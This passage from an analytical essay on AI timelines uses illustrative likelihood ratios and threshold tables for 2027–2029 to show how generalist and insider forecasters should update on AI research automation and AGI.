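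This doesn't show that generalists and insiders also agree about capability. The study compared economists with one another and asked about growth, which can lag years behind AGI. Its scenarios also combined research ability with robotics, so two people who imagined different kinds of AI could appear to disagree about economics. But it does show that forecasts of capability and growth can change independently. In February 2026, members of the LEAP panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than the study's participants had, yet their economic forecasts were about the same.

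The study also helps to sort the indicators between the capability question and the conversion question. Between the slow and rapid scenarios, the economists' median forecast of unemployment in 2030 rose only from 5% to 6%, and their forecast of yearly productivity growth from 2.0% to 3.2%. Calm labor statistics are therefore very weak evidence that capability has stalled. They belong to the conversion question, along with the Remote Labor Index, tests of judgment and revenue from outside software. The time horizon, the capabilities index, AI's speedup of research and most mathematical proofs belong to the capability question. Total revenue belongs to both, since customers need good models and a use for them.

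Naam estimates that, for the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as on Google's. Growth in both horizons would mean that capability is growing, while a narrower gap between them would mean that benchmark skill is turning into useful work.

The next table shows the four possible combinations, with illustrative starting probabilities. The generalist gives a 25% chance to a SAR by the end of 2029 and a 40% chance to quick conversion, which multiply to 10% for the fast view. The insider gives each a 90% chance, so the fast view gets 81%. The generalist's 25% is about twice the 12.6% that superforecasters in Karger and colleagues' study gave to rapid progress, but that scenario also required capable robots.

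| Capability, conversion | What it would look like | Generalist | Insider | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | A SAR by 2029, then AI that can do most office work soon afterwards | 10% | 81% | Insiders |
| Fast, slow | A SAR by 2029, but AI still can't do most jobs years later | 15% | 9% | Both partly wrong |
| Slow, fast | No SAR until the 2030s, then AGI within a year or two | 30% | 9% | Both partly wrong |
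| Slow, slow | No SAR until the 2030s or later, and AGI long after that | 45% | 1% | Generalists |

In the second row, insiders would be right about research automation and wrong about AGI. Generalists could keep their date, but those who chose it because they doubted research automation would need a new reason. In the third row, AGI would arrive later than insiders predicted and probably earlier than generalists predicted.

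### How one report moved two claims

Tom Davidson, who models how AI could speed up its own development, updated strongly toward AI soon fully automating AI research in response to METR's report on Anthropic (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He updated only moderately toward an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

The first update is simple. AI was already better at research than he had realized, and was improving faster, so there was less distance left to cover and AI was covering it more quickly. An explosion depends on a feedback loop, which has to be strong enough to keep accelerating even if computing power stays fixed. Davidson divides it into three stages:

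1. **More capable AI does more research labor.** He now thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability produced a lot of extra labor.
2. **More labor produces more total research effort.** Labor has roughly doubled the pace without running short of computing power, which he thinks rules out the strictest bottleneck theories. Computing power could still become the limit later.
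3. **More effort produces more capable AI.** He thinks this stage is slightly stronger than he had believed, because some recent progress came from new methods such as reinforcement learning being unusually productive.

The evidence on the second stage may be weaker than he suggests. He assumes that growth in computing power hasn't sped up. If Tadepalli is right that it has sped up for computing power used in experiments, Anthropic may have avoided the bottleneck by buying more chips. Davidson has a partial answer to people who doubt that AI caused the speedup. If progress did get faster and extra labor wasn't the reason, then research effort must be producing more than before, which strengthens the case for the third stage.

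He gives no numbers, but as an illustration, his response might correspond to likelihood ratios of 3 to 1 for early automation and 1.5 to 1 for an explosion. Someone who started at 30% on both claims would move to 56% on the first and 39% on the second. A reader who applied the 3 to 1 ratio to both would be treating evidence about the first stage as evidence about the whole loop.

The report should count as weaker evidence on the conversion question than on either claim. As Lorica points out, much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and it's uncertain how far the findings extend to more complex work. An explosion would matter for conversion because a rapidly improving system could learn other occupations sooner. But Davidson thinks that even without an explosion, automating research would make AI progress two to three times as fast.

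### The thresholds

The table below treats each group of thresholds as a single observation, so that several signs of the same trend aren't counted separately. The percentages are illustrative and assume no deliberate slowdown. Most of the thresholds are the ones already set for each indicator. Three are new, two for 2027 (on AI-designed evaluations and on the gap between horizons) and one for a SAR in 2029.

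| End of | Question | Thresholds | Chance if answer is yes / no | If met | If not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Capability | Any two: 50% time horizon above 230 hours; evaluators with inside access credit AI with a 2.5x speedup at a leading company; an agent achieves 80% of the gain from a training method it has not seen | 60% / 20% | Yes, 3 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |
| 2027 | Conversion | Any two: Remote Labor Index at 80%; METR's staff find an AI-designed evaluation useful; benchmark horizon less than 15 times OpenAI's internal one | 50% / 25% | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 1.5 to 1 |
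| 2028 | Capability | Any three: 50% time horizon above 1,300 hours; original authors accept most agent-written papers; AI's speedup at least 2x at a leading company; median researcher there would give up 90% of headcount to keep frontier AI; best ECI score up 24 points in two years | 80% / 20% | Yes, 4 to 1 | No, 4 to 1 |
| 2028 | Conversion | Any three: agents match professionals on half of a set of month-long projects; OpenAI and Anthropic earn $500 billion a year outside software; their total revenue passes $1.5 trillion; shortfall among young exposed workers reaches 35%; mathematicians take up three concepts or conjectures proposed by AI | 50% / 15% | Yes, 3.3 to 1 | No, 1.7 to 1 |
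| 2029 | Capability | Evaluators with inside access confirm that a company has a SAR | 95% / 5% | Yes, 19 to 1 | No, 19 to 1 |
| 2029 | Conversion | Any one: three of the 2028 conversion thresholds, met late; productivity growth of 4.5% a year over 2028 and 2029; unemployment up two points within a year in which output grows 3% | 60% / 12% | Yes, 5 to 1 | No, 2.2 to 1 |

Outsiders should judge whether a threshold has been met wherever they can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that, by the company's own measurements, it had met its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, finish only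 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Both claims can be true, but only because the goal allows human direction and sets no success rate, which makes it a poor threshold.

OpenAI's agents also fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). With skills this uneven, AI could miss one threshold even while its capability is growing fast, so most groups don't require every threshold to be met.

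### A fast sequence and a slow one

In the fast sequence AI meets every group of thresholds, and in the slow sequence it meets none. Each year's ratios replace the previous year's and apply to the starting probabilities, which already reflect METR's report and everything else known by December 2026. The figures below are calculated from the illustrative ones above.

| | Generalist: capability | Generalist: conversion | Generalist: fast view | Insider: capability | Insider: conversion | Insider: fast view |
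|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 40% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Fast, end of 2027 | 50% | 57% | 29% | 96% | 95% | 91% |
| Fast, end of 2028 | 57% | 69% | 39% | 97% | 97% | 94% |
| Fast, end of 2029 | 86% | 77% | 66% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Slow, end of 2027 | 14% | 31% | 4% | 82% | 86% | 70% |
| Slow, end of 2028 | 8% | 28% | 2% | 69% | 84% | 58% |
| Slow, end of 2029 | 2% | 23% | under 1% | 32% | 80% | 26% |

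After two years of fast results, the generalist should still think the fast view is more likely wrong than right. She should change her mind only when evaluators confirm a SAR and the conversion evidence also supports the fast view.

The slow sequence lowers the insider's estimate from 81% to 26%, and nearly all of that drop comes from the capability question. He would still be 80% confident that a SAR, once it existed, would soon lead to AGI, so he could reasonably keep that belief and name a later date. The conversion evidence tests his view even less than the table implies, because weak AI can't do much work outside software, even if its skills would spread easily.

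The generalist and the insider would both learn a great deal about AI from mixed results, but they would still disagree about AGI almost as much as they do now. If AI met the capability thresholds through 2029 but missed the conversion ones, the generalist would become 86% confident in a SAR but only 20% confident in the fast view, while the insider's confidence in the fast view would go from 81% to 80%.

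### Which assumption matters most

How the results depend on each other affects the final estimate far more than any single percentage does. Earlier sections gave 13 likelihood ratios favoring the fast view for the 2027 and 2028 thresholds. Multiplying them all, as if the results were independent, would favor the fast view by more than 100,000 to 1 and raise the generalist's probability for it from 10% to over 99.9%. Grouping the related results raises it to 39%.

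The next table tests the other assumptions by halving or doubling the final odds on each question. Changing either the starting odds or the likelihood ratio by a factor of two would have this effect.

| Change | Generalist after the fast sequence | Insider after the slow sequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 26% |
| Capability odds halved or doubled | 58% or 71% | 15% or 39% |
| Conversion odds halved or doubled | 54% or 75% | 22% or 29% |

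The insider's result depends most on how confident he was in a SAR by the end of 2029, which he can state today. The generalist's depends most on her estimate of conversion, which readers can't infer from her published AGI date. If she gives the fast view a 10% chance, she could be assuming a 25% chance of a SAR and a 40% chance of conversion, or 40% for a SAR and 25% for conversion. After evaluators confirmed a SAR, and before any new evidence on conversion, she would put the fast view at about 35% with the first pair of estimates and about 23% with the second.
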